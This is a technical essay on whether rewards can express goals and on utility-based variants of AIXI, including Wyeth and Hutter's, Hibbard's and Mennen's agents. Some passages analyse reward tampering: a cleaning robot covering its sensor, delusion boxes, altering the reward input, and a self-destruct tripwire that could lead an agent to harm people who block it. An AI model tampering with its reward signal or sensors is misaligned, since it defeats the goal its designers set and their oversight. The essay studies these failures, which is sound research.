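The kitchen-and-hall problem is solved if the state includes what the robot did in the last room, because a one-step reward can then favor doing something different in the next. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar two-state environment where a one-step reward can't produce a certain ranking of policies, but a *reward machine*, which is a reward function with a small memory of its own, can. Formulas of temporal logic, which state conditions such as "eventually"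 and "always", can also produce that ranking, but they can't produce some rankings that ordinary rewards can.

A designer can also keep several rewards separate instead of adding them. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of one-step rewards characterises it. Bowling and colleagues note that this extra expressive power always requires giving up at least one of the axioms.

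AIXI already has the memory that the kitchen-and-hall task needs. Its environment can base rewards on the whole history, so AIXI's designer needs only the first four axioms. Wyeth and Hutter say that results on the reward hypothesis typically rest on Markov assumptions that don't apply to AIXI. Bowling and colleagues' theorem allows the environment, but not the reward, to depend on the whole history.

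### Objections to the other axioms

The first four axioms are harder to avoid, because any agent that maximises expected utility has to satisfy them. That includes both Dewey's agent and AIXI, so objections to these axioms aren't reasons to prefer a built-in utility over a reward input.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the reward hypothesis among three assumptions they think the field accepts too readily. They mainly question completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. They ask how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale, and cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's point that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only longer or heavier. A designer who writes a reward function has to rank every such pair, including pairs they have no view on.

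They also object to independence, citing a paradox that Maurice Allais published in 1953. In its usual form, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function for money makes both preferences maximize expected utility.

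Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan don't want to abandon rewards, but they ask researchers to know what using a reward rules out and to consider other ways of describing goals, such as constraints, logical formulas and open-ended goals.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, extend the objections with an argument from biology. They argue that completeness fails because evolution produces organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, that occupy different niches, and nothing makes one better than the other. This is a weak argument against the reward hypothesis, which concerns an agent's goals and doesn't require ranking organisms against each other. Hamidi and Deacon themselves say that evolution has no goals and that they aren't contesting the hypothesis on its own terms.

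Their argument about independence is stronger. An organism has to keep its temperature, acidity and other variables within survivable limits. A fixed formula can combine these needs into one number, so having many of them isn't a problem in itself. But an animal that gathers as much food as it can while keeping its risk of death below a set level has the same kind of goal as the robot with the vases, and no expected reward can represent it. The argument depends on that cap on risk, because an animal that instead gave death a very low utility and weighed it against food would satisfy independence, even though death is a hard limit.

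Hamidi and Deacon also ask where rewards come from. In engineering, a person supplies the reward function. Biologists explain rewards by the body's need to stay within its limits, and those limits by evolution. Hamidi and Deacon think this explanation must end in the physics of systems that maintain and reproduce themselves, and that an agent whose reward function comes from an engineer has only borrowed its standards. This is a claim about what makes something an agent, and it would apply equally to Dewey's agent, whose utility function also comes from its designer.

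### Turning a history utility into rewards

If a designer accepts the first four axioms, a history utility and a reward sum can express the same preferences. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) recommends separating the form of a goal representation from its meaning, as linguists and logicians do for language. In these terms, converting utility to reward changes the goal's form but keeps its ranking of policies.

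If the agent has a finite life of $m$ steps, Hibbard's single reward of $U(h_m)$ at the last step is enough to express the goal. AIXI's rewards must lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, but there are only finitely many histories, so the designer can shift and scale $U$ to fit that range.

An agent with an infinite life has no last step, so the designer has to pay along the way. Bowling and colleagues mention a reward equal to the change in utility at each step, $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$, but this requires a utility for every unfinished history. Wyeth and Hutter define a suitable quantity, the lowest utility that any continuation of a history $h$ could still have:

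$$g(h)=\inf_{\omega\ \text{continues}\ h}u(\omega)$$

Here $\omega$ is a complete, infinite history. We can think of $g(h)$ as the utility already guaranteed. It never falls as the history grows, because each step only removes possible continuations.

At step $t$, the designer pays the rise in the guarantee, divided by that step's discount $\gamma_t$, which must be above zero:

$$r_t=\frac{g(h_t)-g(h_{t-1})}{\gamma_t}$$

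When the agent adds up its discounted rewards, the discounts cancel, and so do all the guarantees except the first and last:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\gamma_t r_t=g(h_n)-g(h_0)$$

If $u$ is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference to it, $g(h_n)$ approaches the utility of the whole history as $n$ grows. The rewards then add up to that utility minus the starting guarantee, $g(h_0)$. Subtracting $g(h_0)$ doesn't affect which policy is best, because it is the same for every policy.

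For example, suppose a robot's utility is $1-1/T$ if its sensor first reads "dirty" at step $T$, and 1 if this never happens. After $n$ clean readings, the worst outcome is a dirty reading at the next step, so the guarantee is $1-1/(n+1)$. The table shows the rewards for an unbroken run of clean readings when the discount is $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$.

| Step | Guaranteed utility | Rise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
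| 1 | 0.500 | 0.5000 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.1667 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.0091 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 0.0024 | 2,497 |

The discounted rewards correctly add up to 1, but the individual rewards grow without limit because the discount shrinks faster than the rises do. This violates AIXI's assumption that rewards have a maximum. A designer who can choose the discount could use $\gamma_t=1/(t(t+1))$ for this utility and give a reward of exactly 1 for each clean reading. If the discount is fixed, there may be no way to keep the rewards bounded.

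The conversion can fail if the utility isn't continuous. Suppose a life with no dirty readings is worth 1 and every other life is worth 0. However long the robot has kept the floor clean, a dirty reading is still possible, so the guarantee stays at 0 and the robot never receives any reward, even in a life worth 1.

### What the conversion leaves out

The conversion shows that the best policy for the utility is also best for the rewards if the agent knows how the rewards work. Dewey's agent knows its utility function from the start, but AIXI has to learn what brings reward, and how fast it can learn this depends on when the rewards arrive.

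Suppose a robot can wash one cup or one plate at each of ten steps. Its utility is the number of cups it washes. AIXI considers two reward rules equally likely, one that counts cups and one that counts plates, and can tell them apart only by the rewards it receives.

| Agent | Expected number of cups |
|---|---|
| Utility built in | 10 |
| AIXI, paid after each step | 9.5 |
| AIXI, paid at the last step | 5 |

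If AIXI receives a reward after each step, it has to guess which rule is correct only once. Hibbard's construction gives the right total in every case, but it is a very poor way to teach an agent its goal, because the only reward comes at the end, when the agent has no steps left to use what it learns.

Someone also has to compute the rewards. Bowling and colleagues warn that this can require a complete memory of the history, which may be beyond any bounded agent or observer. If the agent's life is infinite, whoever computes them must also work out the worst possible continuation at every step.

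The conversion also assumes that every reward equals the amount the formula prescribes. Like Hibbard's argument, it fails when the agent can alter its reward input. A designer could remove from AIXI's prior every program whose rewards depart from the formula, but AIXI would then know its utility function in advance and learn nothing about its goal from the rewards, which would make it equivalent to Dewey's agent.

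A reward function that depends only on the agent's history also can't express every utility function over possible worlds. *Utility versus Reward function*, a forum post on how far the two are equivalent, groups worlds by the history the agent has in them. A utility function can assign different numbers to worlds in the same group, but the reward function can't.

Suppose the cleaning robot's sensor is covered and a human may have swept the floor. The robot's history is the same whether or not the floor was swept. If the probability that the floor is clean is 0.7, a device could give a reward of 0.7 in both cases. This reward has the correct expected value, so an agent that assigns the same probabilities as the device would rank its policies correctly. But the reward depends on the probability the device assigns to the floor being clean. If the device wrongly assigned 0.9, it would give a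 reward of 0.9 even if the floor were dirty.

Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to a designer who has their own observations and bases the agent's rewards on them. With a second camera under the cover, the device could give a reward of 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one, and the robot would get information from the reward that its own sensor couldn't provide. If that camera failed as well, the device would have to give the same reward for both.

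## AIXI with a general utility function: Wyeth and Hutter

If a designer converts a utility function over histories into rewards, AIXI has to learn from those rewards what the designer already knew. Wyeth and Hutter skip the conversion and give AIXI the utility function directly, so the environment doesn't have to send a reward. Dewey and Heinisch had proposed similar agents for finite lifetimes. Wyeth and Hutter also allow infinite lifetimes, and believe theirs is the first rigorous treatment of a general class of utility functions for AIXI.

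The main difficulty is semimeasure loss, because a general utility function must assign a value to a history when a hypothesis stops producing percepts.

### The definition

Utility-based AIXI keeps the original's actions and universal prior. Its utility function $u$ assigns a number, 0 or higher, to every infinite history and to every finite one. The finite histories matter because of semimeasure loss. If the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, the loss of hypothesis $\nu$ at that step is

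$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_x\nu(x\mid ha)$$

For example, if a hypothesis assigns probability 0.5 to a sensor reading of 1 and 0.3 to a reading of 0, its loss is 0.2.

Wyeth and Hutter assign the missing 0.2 to the history that ends at $h$. They prove that this turns each hypothesis, combined with a policy, into exactly one ordinary probability distribution $P$ over finite and infinite histories. The expected utility of a policy $\pi$ is then an ordinary average:

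$$V^{\pi}_{u}=\sum_{h\ \text{finite}}P^{\pi}(h)\,u(h)+\int_{\omega\ \text{infinite}}u(\omega)\,dP^{\pi}(\omega)$$

Here $P^{\pi}(h)$ is the probability that the history ends at exactly $h$, according to the agent's weighted mixture of hypotheses. The integral is the counterpart of the sum for histories that never end. The agent follows the policy with the highest $V^{\pi}_{u}$.

As before, a reward agent is the special case in which $u(h)$ is the discounted sum of the rewards in $h$.

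### Why the utility function must be continuous

With an infinite lifetime, there may be no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the environment pays the agent only once, the first time it takes action 1. If that happens at step $t$, the payment is $1-1/t$, and there is no discount for waiting. Acting at step 10 is worth 0.9 and acting at step 11 is worth about 0.909. Whenever the agent plans to act, it would do better to act one step later, but if it waits forever it gets nothing. (Hutter's agent that keeps postponing its holiday has the same problem.)

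To rule this out, Wyeth and Hutter require $u$ to be *continuous*. This means that for any infinite history $\omega$, the lowest and highest utilities among all histories that share its first $n$ steps both approach $u(\omega)$ as $n$ grows. The example fails this condition at the history where the agent never acts, which has utility 0. However long the agent has waited, it could still get almost 1, so the highest utility does not approach 0.

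Discounting would fix the example. If a reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, acting at step $t$ is worth $2^{-t}(1-1/t)$, which is highest at step 2. More generally, a discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous if the discounts add up to a finite number, because events after step $n$ can change the total only by an amount that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists because there are only finitely many actions and percepts at each step. Some infinite sequence of policies has values that approach the best possible value. Infinitely many of these policies choose the same first action. Of those, infinitely many also agree on what to do at step 2 after every possible first percept, and so on. These shared choices define a single policy, and for any given step, some policies in the sequence agree with it up to that step. By continuity, the effect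 of later differences on value shrinks toward zero, so this policy reaches the best possible value.

Some discontinuous utilities also have a best policy. One example is the utility from the previous section that is 1 only for a life without dirty readings. A robot whose cleaning always works can maximize it by cleaning at every step.

The continuity condition also covers finite histories, so any penalty for ending must shrink towards zero the later the history ends. A utility of 1 for every unending history and 0 for every finite one isn't continuous, because a finite history can match an unending one for any number of steps before it stops.

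### Rewards earned before the end

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) compare two formulas that theorists have used for reward sums. The formulas differ in how they treat programs that stop producing percepts.

The older, *iterative* formula, used in Hutter's one-line definition of AIXI, counts rewards only in histories that reach the last step, $m$. A program that stops before then doesn't match any complete sequence of percepts, so the formula leaves out even the rewards it did produce. If the lifetime is infinite, only histories that never end count. The newer, *recursive* formula counts each reward as it arrives, including rewards in histories that end early.

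In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the agent chooses between two actions at each step. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$.

Always taking action 1 is worth 1 under both formulas. An agent that always takes action 2 receives its payment at step $t$ only if it survives all $t$ steps, which has probability $2^{-t}$. The recursive formula therefore gives

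$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2=\frac{2}{3}$$

The iterative formula gives 0, because an agent that always takes action 2 has no chance of surviving forever. Both formulas rank action 1 higher here, but the iterative one would do so however large the reward for action 2 was.

### Semimeasure loss as a chance of death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define an agent as dying at step $t$ if the environment returns no percept at that step. A policy selects actions only after percepts, so the agent can't act again. The semimeasure loss is then the probability of death.

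Wyeth and Hutter compare this with a more familiar model, in which an agent that dies enters a state it can never leave and receives the same percept forever. They prove that every policy has the same value in both models if the reward in that state is 0. AIXI therefore behaves as if death gave a reward of 0 at every step, although its definition doesn't specify this reward.

The zero point of the reward scale therefore matters. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, because every policy gains the same amount. Here it can, because the agent stops receiving the constant when it dies.

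Suppose the cleaning robot from earlier has a lifetime of 20 steps and can also press a switch that ends its percepts immediately. The table shows its expected total reward before and after its designer subtracts 1 from every reward.

| Plan | Rewards of 0 and 1 | Rewards of −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18 | −2 |
| Cover the sensor | 19 | −1 |
| Press the switch | 0 | 0 |

The switch goes from the worst plan to the best. Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this for AIμ, which knows its environment. If rewards can't be negative and the agent can still expect some reward, it never chooses an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it chooses such an action whenever one is available.

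Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety mechanism. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further. Existing proposals for such "tripwires" need someone to specify a condition that the agent must not violate, and a clever agent might get around it. This one needs no such condition. But they admit that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to end its existence is a hard design problem. The theorem covers only the agent's preferences, not what it might do to people who kept it from destroying itself.

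AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but its evidence is biased because it never observes its own death. Suppose it starts out considering two hypotheses equally likely, and both predict the same percepts, but under one the agent has a 10% chance of dying at each step. Each step it survives multiplies the relative weight of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9, so that hypothesis has about 11% of the total weight after 20 steps and about 0.5% after 50. The agent would make the same updates if the dangerous hypothesis were true and it had survived by luck.

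Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step approaches zero along the path it takes, whatever the true risk. AIXI may still believe that other actions are deadly. For example, if it has always stayed away from a cliff, its survival isn't evidence that jumping is safe.

### Semimeasure loss as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. A hypothesis can represent the robot's destruction as an endless run of blank sensor readings, which involves no semimeasure loss. A program can also stop for reasons unrelated to the robot, and they suggest it might just have failed to make further predictions.

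On this view, the history continues, but the hypothesis doesn't specify how. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, a program outputs fair coin tosses forever with probability 1/2 and otherwise outputs nothing. The first toss is heads with probability 1/4 and tails with probability 1/4, which leaves 1/2 unassigned. If the unassigned half could be split between heads and tails in any way, the probability of heads could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4.

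A set of candidate distributions like this is called a *credal set*, a concept from imprecise probability theory. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes credal sets as a way to represent uncertainty that no single distribution can capture, and uses a related method to plan for the worst case.

To choose between policies, the agent still needs one number for each. Wyeth and Hutter use the *Choquet integral*, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a utility that is never negative, it is

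$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^{\infty}\nu(u\ge b)\,db$$

where $\nu(u\ge b)$ is the probability that the hypothesis definitely assigns to histories worth at least $b$. Unassigned probability counts towards this only if every possible continuation is worth at least $b$. For bounded utilities, the result equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the credal set gives.

Wyeth and Hutter show that the Choquet integral can be calculated more simply, as the ordinary expected utility when each history $h$ that breaks off has utility $g(h)$. As in the previous section's reward conversion, $g(h)$ is the lowest utility that any infinite continuation of $h$ could have.

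The lowest possible reward in the perilous environment is 1, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step. The table shows what each reading assigns to a history that ends when the agent always takes action 2.

| Payments received | Probability | Utility if the agent is dead | Utility with the worst continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1.5 |
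| 2 | 1/8 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1.75 | 1.875 |

After $n$ payments, the utilities are $2-2\cdot 2^{-n}$ and $2-2^{-n}$. Averaging over all $n$ gives 2/3 under the death reading, as before. With the worst continuation, the average is

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}2^{-(n+1)}\,(2-2^{-n})=\frac{4}{3}$$

Action 1 has no semimeasure loss, so it's still worth 1, and the agent now prefers action 2.

Assuming the worst makes the agent take the riskier action because the worst possible reward, 1, is better than the 0 that a dead agent gets. If action 2 ended the interaction with probability $q$ instead of 1/2, always taking it would be worth $2(1-q)/(1+q)$ under the death reading and $2/(1+q)$ with the worst continuation. The agent would then prefer action 2 only if $q$ is below 1/3 under the death reading, but at every $q$ below 1 with the worst continuation, where it is indifferent at $q = 1$.

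The Choquet integral takes the worst case over every infinite history that starts with the same steps, so the worst continuation can conflict with the agent's policy or the environment's rules. This agent always takes action 2, but the calculation includes a reward of 1, which the environment gives only for action 1.

### When the two readings agree

When utility is a sum of rewards, both readings give the same value if rewards can't be negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards. The worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 at every step, as under the death reading. These are the usual assumptions about rewards in AIXI, so the standard recursive formula fits either reading.

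Subtracting 1 from both rewards in the perilous environment makes them 0 and 1. Under both readings, always taking action 1 is then worth 0 and always taking action 2 is worth 1/3. The subtraction changes which action the death reading favours, but not which one the Choquet integral favours. Adding a constant to the utility of every infinite history changes every Choquet value by that constant, so an agent that assumes the worst continuation doesn't become suicidal when its designer shifts the reward scale. For the cleaning robot with rewards of −1 and 0, pressing the switch would be worth −20.

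An agent that uses the Choquet integral is still an expected-utility maximiser, with $g(h)$ as its utility for broken-off histories. It therefore satisfies the first four axioms behind the reward hypothesis, provided that the gambles include broken-off histories. But not every expected-utility maximiser can be described with a Choquet integral. Under the death reading, a designer can value a broken-off history above its worst continuation, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that the Choquet integral can't represent every such utility.

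### How closely an algorithm can approach the value

AIXI is uncomputable under either reading, but algorithms can approximate some uncomputable quantities better than others. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be *limit computable*, which means that some algorithm's guesses converge on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when they are close. They think an ideal without this property is useless as a guide to practical research.

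Computability is another reason to prefer the recursive formula. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that, with an infinite lifetime, the iterative version of AIXI isn't limit computable even if the agent only has to come within a small margin of the best value. The recursive version is limit computable with the same margin. Without a margin, the agent might have to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value, which can be much harder than choosing between them.

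*Lower semicomputability* is a stronger property of the value itself. A number has this property if an algorithm can produce estimates that never fall and that converge on the number. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value is lower semicomputable whenever the utility function is.

Running the programs in parallel shows why. At any moment, some haven't produced their next percept, and the algorithm can't determine whether they have stopped or are just slow. It can treat them all as stopped and give each history its guaranteed utility, $g(h)$. If a program later produces another percept, the guarantee stays the same or rises, so the algorithm never lowers its estimate. For action 2 in the perilous environment, the estimates are 1, 1.25, 1.3125 and so on, approaching 4/3.

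Under the death reading, a new percept can lower the estimate. If a designer values a broken-off history at 5 and its continuation at 3, the estimate falls when a slow program that seemed to have stopped produces another percept. Negative rewards also lower the estimate, since each one reduces the total. Wyeth and Hutter note that if the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0, reversing their signs gives a value that an algorithm can approach from above, but typically not from below.

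The agent still can't determine which action to take from estimates that only rise. One action's estimate may stay at 0.8 and another's at 0.9 for a long time before the first estimate overtakes the second.

### Open questions

Wyeth and Hutter say that treating semimeasure loss as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. An agent could instead use Solomonoff's normalisation, which rescales the probabilities at each step so that they sum to 1. In the perilous environment, normalisation would make action 2 look perfectly safe, and always taking it would be worth 2. The same policy is worth 0, 2/3, 4/3 or 2, depending on how the calculation handles the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter don't think there is a canonical way to redistribute it, but suggest looking for a normalisation with a philosophical justification.

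Pessimism might also follow from the universal prior itself. *Take over my project*, a forum post by Wyeth, starts from the known result that an algorithm's average performance is of the same order as its worst performance when its inputs come from the universal distribution. Wyeth conjectures that something similar holds for planning, so that an ordinary Bayesian agent with a universal prior should often plan for the worst. He had roughly proved a weak version for computable planners in his notes, but he stopped working on the project and offered it to other researchers.

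A prior under which no history breaks off could remove the problem, because a designer would only need to assign utilities to infinite histories. In August 2026, Wyeth posted *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, which describes a limit-computable mixture of hypotheses that never stop producing predictions. Its algorithm converts every program into a proper probability distribution and leaves the program's predictions unchanged if they already form one. The new mixture predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor in the long run, but the usual universal distribution does better on some sequences. The proof hasn't been peer-reviewed, and Hutter and Andrej Muchnik had earlier conjectured that a mixture of this kind wasn't limit computable.

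*AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth's post introducing the paper, describes it as an early conference paper without complete proofs and makes no claim that the agent is safe. Wyeth doesn't expect a safe and useful utility function to be easy to write down, and the paper doesn't attempt to provide one.

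## Utility over a model of the world: Hibbard's and Mennen's agents

Wyeth and Hutter's agent applies its utility function to a record of actions and percepts, so its designer has to describe a goal such as a clean floor in terms of motor commands and sensor readings. The agent in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* instead averages utility over the possible hidden states of a model it has learned.

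Hibbard explains the idea with his dogs. He couldn't see or hear them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged from this that they were reasonably happy. A trick that made the dogs look happy wouldn't help him, because he would then know less about how they really were.

### Learning the model first

AIXI keeps every program that fits its history. Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable one:

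$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

These programs can include random steps, and $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ produces the percepts in $h$ in response to the actions in $h$. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 produces the readings 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that alternates between 1 and 0 produces them with certainty, so the agent would prefer the alternating program if it were at most 2 bits longer than the random one.

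For an initial training period, the agent follows a temporary utility function that makes it explore. It then switches to its real one.

The designer has to write the real utility function before anyone knows what the model will look like. Hibbard has the designer write a *specification*, which the agent matches to something in the model after it has learned the model. A specification can include text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. If the utility is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the agent has to find both John Smith and his health in its model.

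### Why the agent leaves the delusion box off

In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is true if exactly one of the old $r$ and $v$ was true, but this result is flipped 1% of the time.

The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. It also has a simple delusion box, a switch that replaces both readings with values the agent chooses. Its utility is 1 at each step where a certain part of its action equals "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise, so it has to know $r$ to do well.

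The agent can work out that $r$ exists. Apart from occasional errors, the readings repeat every seven steps, and two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to track a position in that cycle. If the agent turns the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually continues without losing count. Something the agent can't see must therefore store the position. Hibbard wrote a short program that checked 1,458 candidate sets of rules, and only the true rules (in two equivalent forms) reproduced the cycle.

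The agent leaves the box off because it then always knows $r$, which equals the value of $s$ it saw one step earlier. If it turned the box on for good, it would still know $r$ at the first step, but it would then be right 99% of the time for two steps, about 98% at the next, and eventually only half the time. Choosing pleasant readings wouldn't help, because the history also records that the box was on, and in the learned model such readings carry no information about $r$.

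In his second example, the agent has to predict the next value of a variable that it can observe directly. The variable takes a new random value every four steps and keeps it in between. The agent can be certain on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so its average utility is 0.875. If the box were always on, it would have to guess every time, and its average would be 0.5.

These examples show that the agent won't leave the box on permanently, but they don't rule out its using the box some of the time. In the second example, the agent needs to look only once every four steps, so it would lose nothing by using the box in between. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything.

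Hibbard argues that such agents keep observing because better estimates raise their utility. This is true when the agent can use the estimate to choose a better action. But an agent that is 70% sure a floor is clean, and can do nothing about it, has an expected utility of 0.7 whether or not it looks. Hibbard presents his results as two examples and doesn't claim a proof for a broad class of agents.

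### Mennen's agent

Alex Mennen proposed his variant of AIXI in 2012, in response to Heinisch's. It starts from a small rearrangement of AIXI's formula. AIXI multiplies each possible sum of rewards by the total weight of the programs that produce those percepts. All of these programs produce the same rewards, so the reward sum can go inside the sum over programs without changing anything. Mennen then replaces it with a utility that depends on the program:

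$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\ldots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=x_1\ldots x_m}u(q,a_1\ldots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each $q$ is a deterministic program, so the program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens in that world, including events the agent never perceives. In the two-tape picture, $u$ can depend on the contents of the environment's private work tape. The agent can't read that tape, so it averages $u$ over all the programs that fit its percepts.

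Mennen assumes that the utilities are bounded. For infinite lifetimes, he also requires a form of continuity, for the same reason as Wyeth and Hutter.

Heinisch pointed out that her framework already includes this agent. The average utility of the programs that fit a complete history is itself a function of the history:

$$u(h)=\frac{\sum_{q\ \text{fits}\ h}u(q,a_1\ldots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_{q\ \text{fits}\ h}2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

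Mennen's version still changes the designer's job. The designer assigns values to worlds, and the agent's prior turns them into values for histories.

### The cleaning robot with a world utility

If the cleaning robot counts the steps on which the room is clean instead of readings of 1, cleaning is still worth $0.9m$. Covering the sensor is worth 0 because the room stays dirty, so the robot cleans for every $m$.

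| Lifetime $m$ | Clean | Cover the sensor | Cover the sensor, valued by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 20 | 18 | 0 | 19 |
| 100 | 90 | 0 | 99 |

A longer life makes covering the sensor more attractive to the reward agent, but it gives this robot a stronger reason to clean. The robot also gains nothing from the photograph that made one of the earlier history utilities fail, because in its model a photograph doesn't clean the floor.

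However, the example gives the robot a model that already contains a room, and a learned model might not have one. The cover never comes off, and each cleaning attempt is independent of the last, so a program can predict every reading with a few rules about the robot's actions, such as "after cleaning, output 1 with probability 0.9" and "once the cover is on, output 1". A program that also tracks the floor would be longer and predict no better, so Hibbard's agent would choose the program that doesn't track it.

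The specification "the floor is clean" would then match nothing in the model, or it might match the sensor reading as the closest thing available. If it matched the sensor reading, the robot would cover its sensor, as the reward agent does.

The model is more likely to include a room if the room's condition affects later percepts. Suppose the reading goes back to 0 when the robot removes the cover. A program then has to store the fact that the floor is dirty while the sensor reads 1, just as Hibbard's agent needed a hidden variable to explain the cycle. A second sensor would also help.

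### Different worlds, same percepts

Even if every program in the running contains a room, percepts can't always settle what has happened in it. Suppose a robot can clean with a blower or a mop, and its utility is the share of the floor's dirt that it removes. Its sensor reports the share removed from the visible part. Two programs fit everything it has observed:

- In the first program, which is 3 bits long, the blower removes all the dirt from the room.
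- In the second, which is 4 bits long, the blower pushes it all under a cupboard that the robot can't move or see beneath.

In both, the mop removes four fifths of the dirt and leaves the rest in view. The first program has two thirds of the total weight, and the agents value the tools as follows:

| Agent | Blower | Mop |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, rewarded by the sensor | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hibbard's | 1 | 0.8 |
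| Mennen's | 0.67 | 0.8 |

AIXI prefers the blower because both programs predict a perfect reading. Hibbard's agent also prefers the blower, because it keeps only the more probable program. Mennen's agent takes the cupboard into account and chooses the mop.

More data won't help Mennen's agent tell the two programs apart, because they predict the same readings after every action. Its choice also depends on the programming language. If another language made the second program 6 bits long, the blower would be worth about 0.89 and the agent would switch to it. When AIXI learns to predict, observations can eventually correct a poor choice of language, but they can't change the relative weights of programs that differ only in facts that never affect a percept.

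The same problem arises with the sensor cover. Suppose Mennen's robot gives a share $w$ of its belief to programs in which the cover keeps the room clean from the second step on, and the rest to programs in which the room stays dirty. Covering is then worth $w(m-1)$, the same expression as for AIXI. But AIXI's $w$ was a belief about the reading, and each reading of 1 raised it, whereas this robot's $w$ is a belief about the room, which readings of 1 leave unchanged. If $w$ starts low, the robot therefore keeps leaving the sensor uncovered, but if $w$ starts high enough for it to cover the sensor, it never discovers that the cover doesn't keep the room clean.

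The designer also has to write $u$ so that it identifies a clean floor in any program the agent might consider. One program might represent the floor as a grid of tiles and another as a cloud of particles, and neither comes with labels. Heinisch raised a version of this objection with Mennen, saying that the designer would still have to specify which programs contain delusion boxes. Mennen thought this would be fairly straightforward, because AIXI already considers programs that send the same percepts while doing different things in the background. AIXI does consider such programs, but $u$ must still distinguish the ones that contain a clean floor.

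Hibbard concedes that a specification may match nothing in the learned model, or several things at once. If it matches nothing, the agent either fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. He treats specifications as prior assumptions about the environment and accepts that his approach won't work in every environment. AIXI's designer doesn't face this problem, because $r(x)$ reads the same part of the percept whatever the environment.

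### When the agent changes its model

A specification that matches at first can stop matching as the agent learns more. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes this problem. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and states that its model contains. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model, which may not contain atoms as separate objects. The new model is better, but the agent's utility function no longer applies to it.

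De Blanc notes that a utility defined on percepts avoids this crisis, because the set of possible percepts stays the same when the model changes. AIXI's reward input has this advantage. He still finds this approach unsatisfactory, because designers care about changes in the world and a reward is only a proxy for them.

His own proposal is to translate. For each state $s'$ of the new model, a map $\phi$ gives a probability for each state $s$ of the old one. The utility of the new state is then the average of the old utilities:

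$$u_{\text{new}}(s')=\sum_s\phi(s\mid s')\,u_{\text{old}}(s)$$

A program searches for $\phi$ and a map in the other direction that together let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. One model imitates the other by translating a state into its own terms, predicting the effect of an action, and translating the result back. The two models should also predict similar percepts.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five squares. The best translation that his program found was close to this:

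| New square | Old square |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The translated utility is 1 at square 5 and 0 elsewhere, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been the old square 3, it would now aim for square 4 and value the middle square about half as much.

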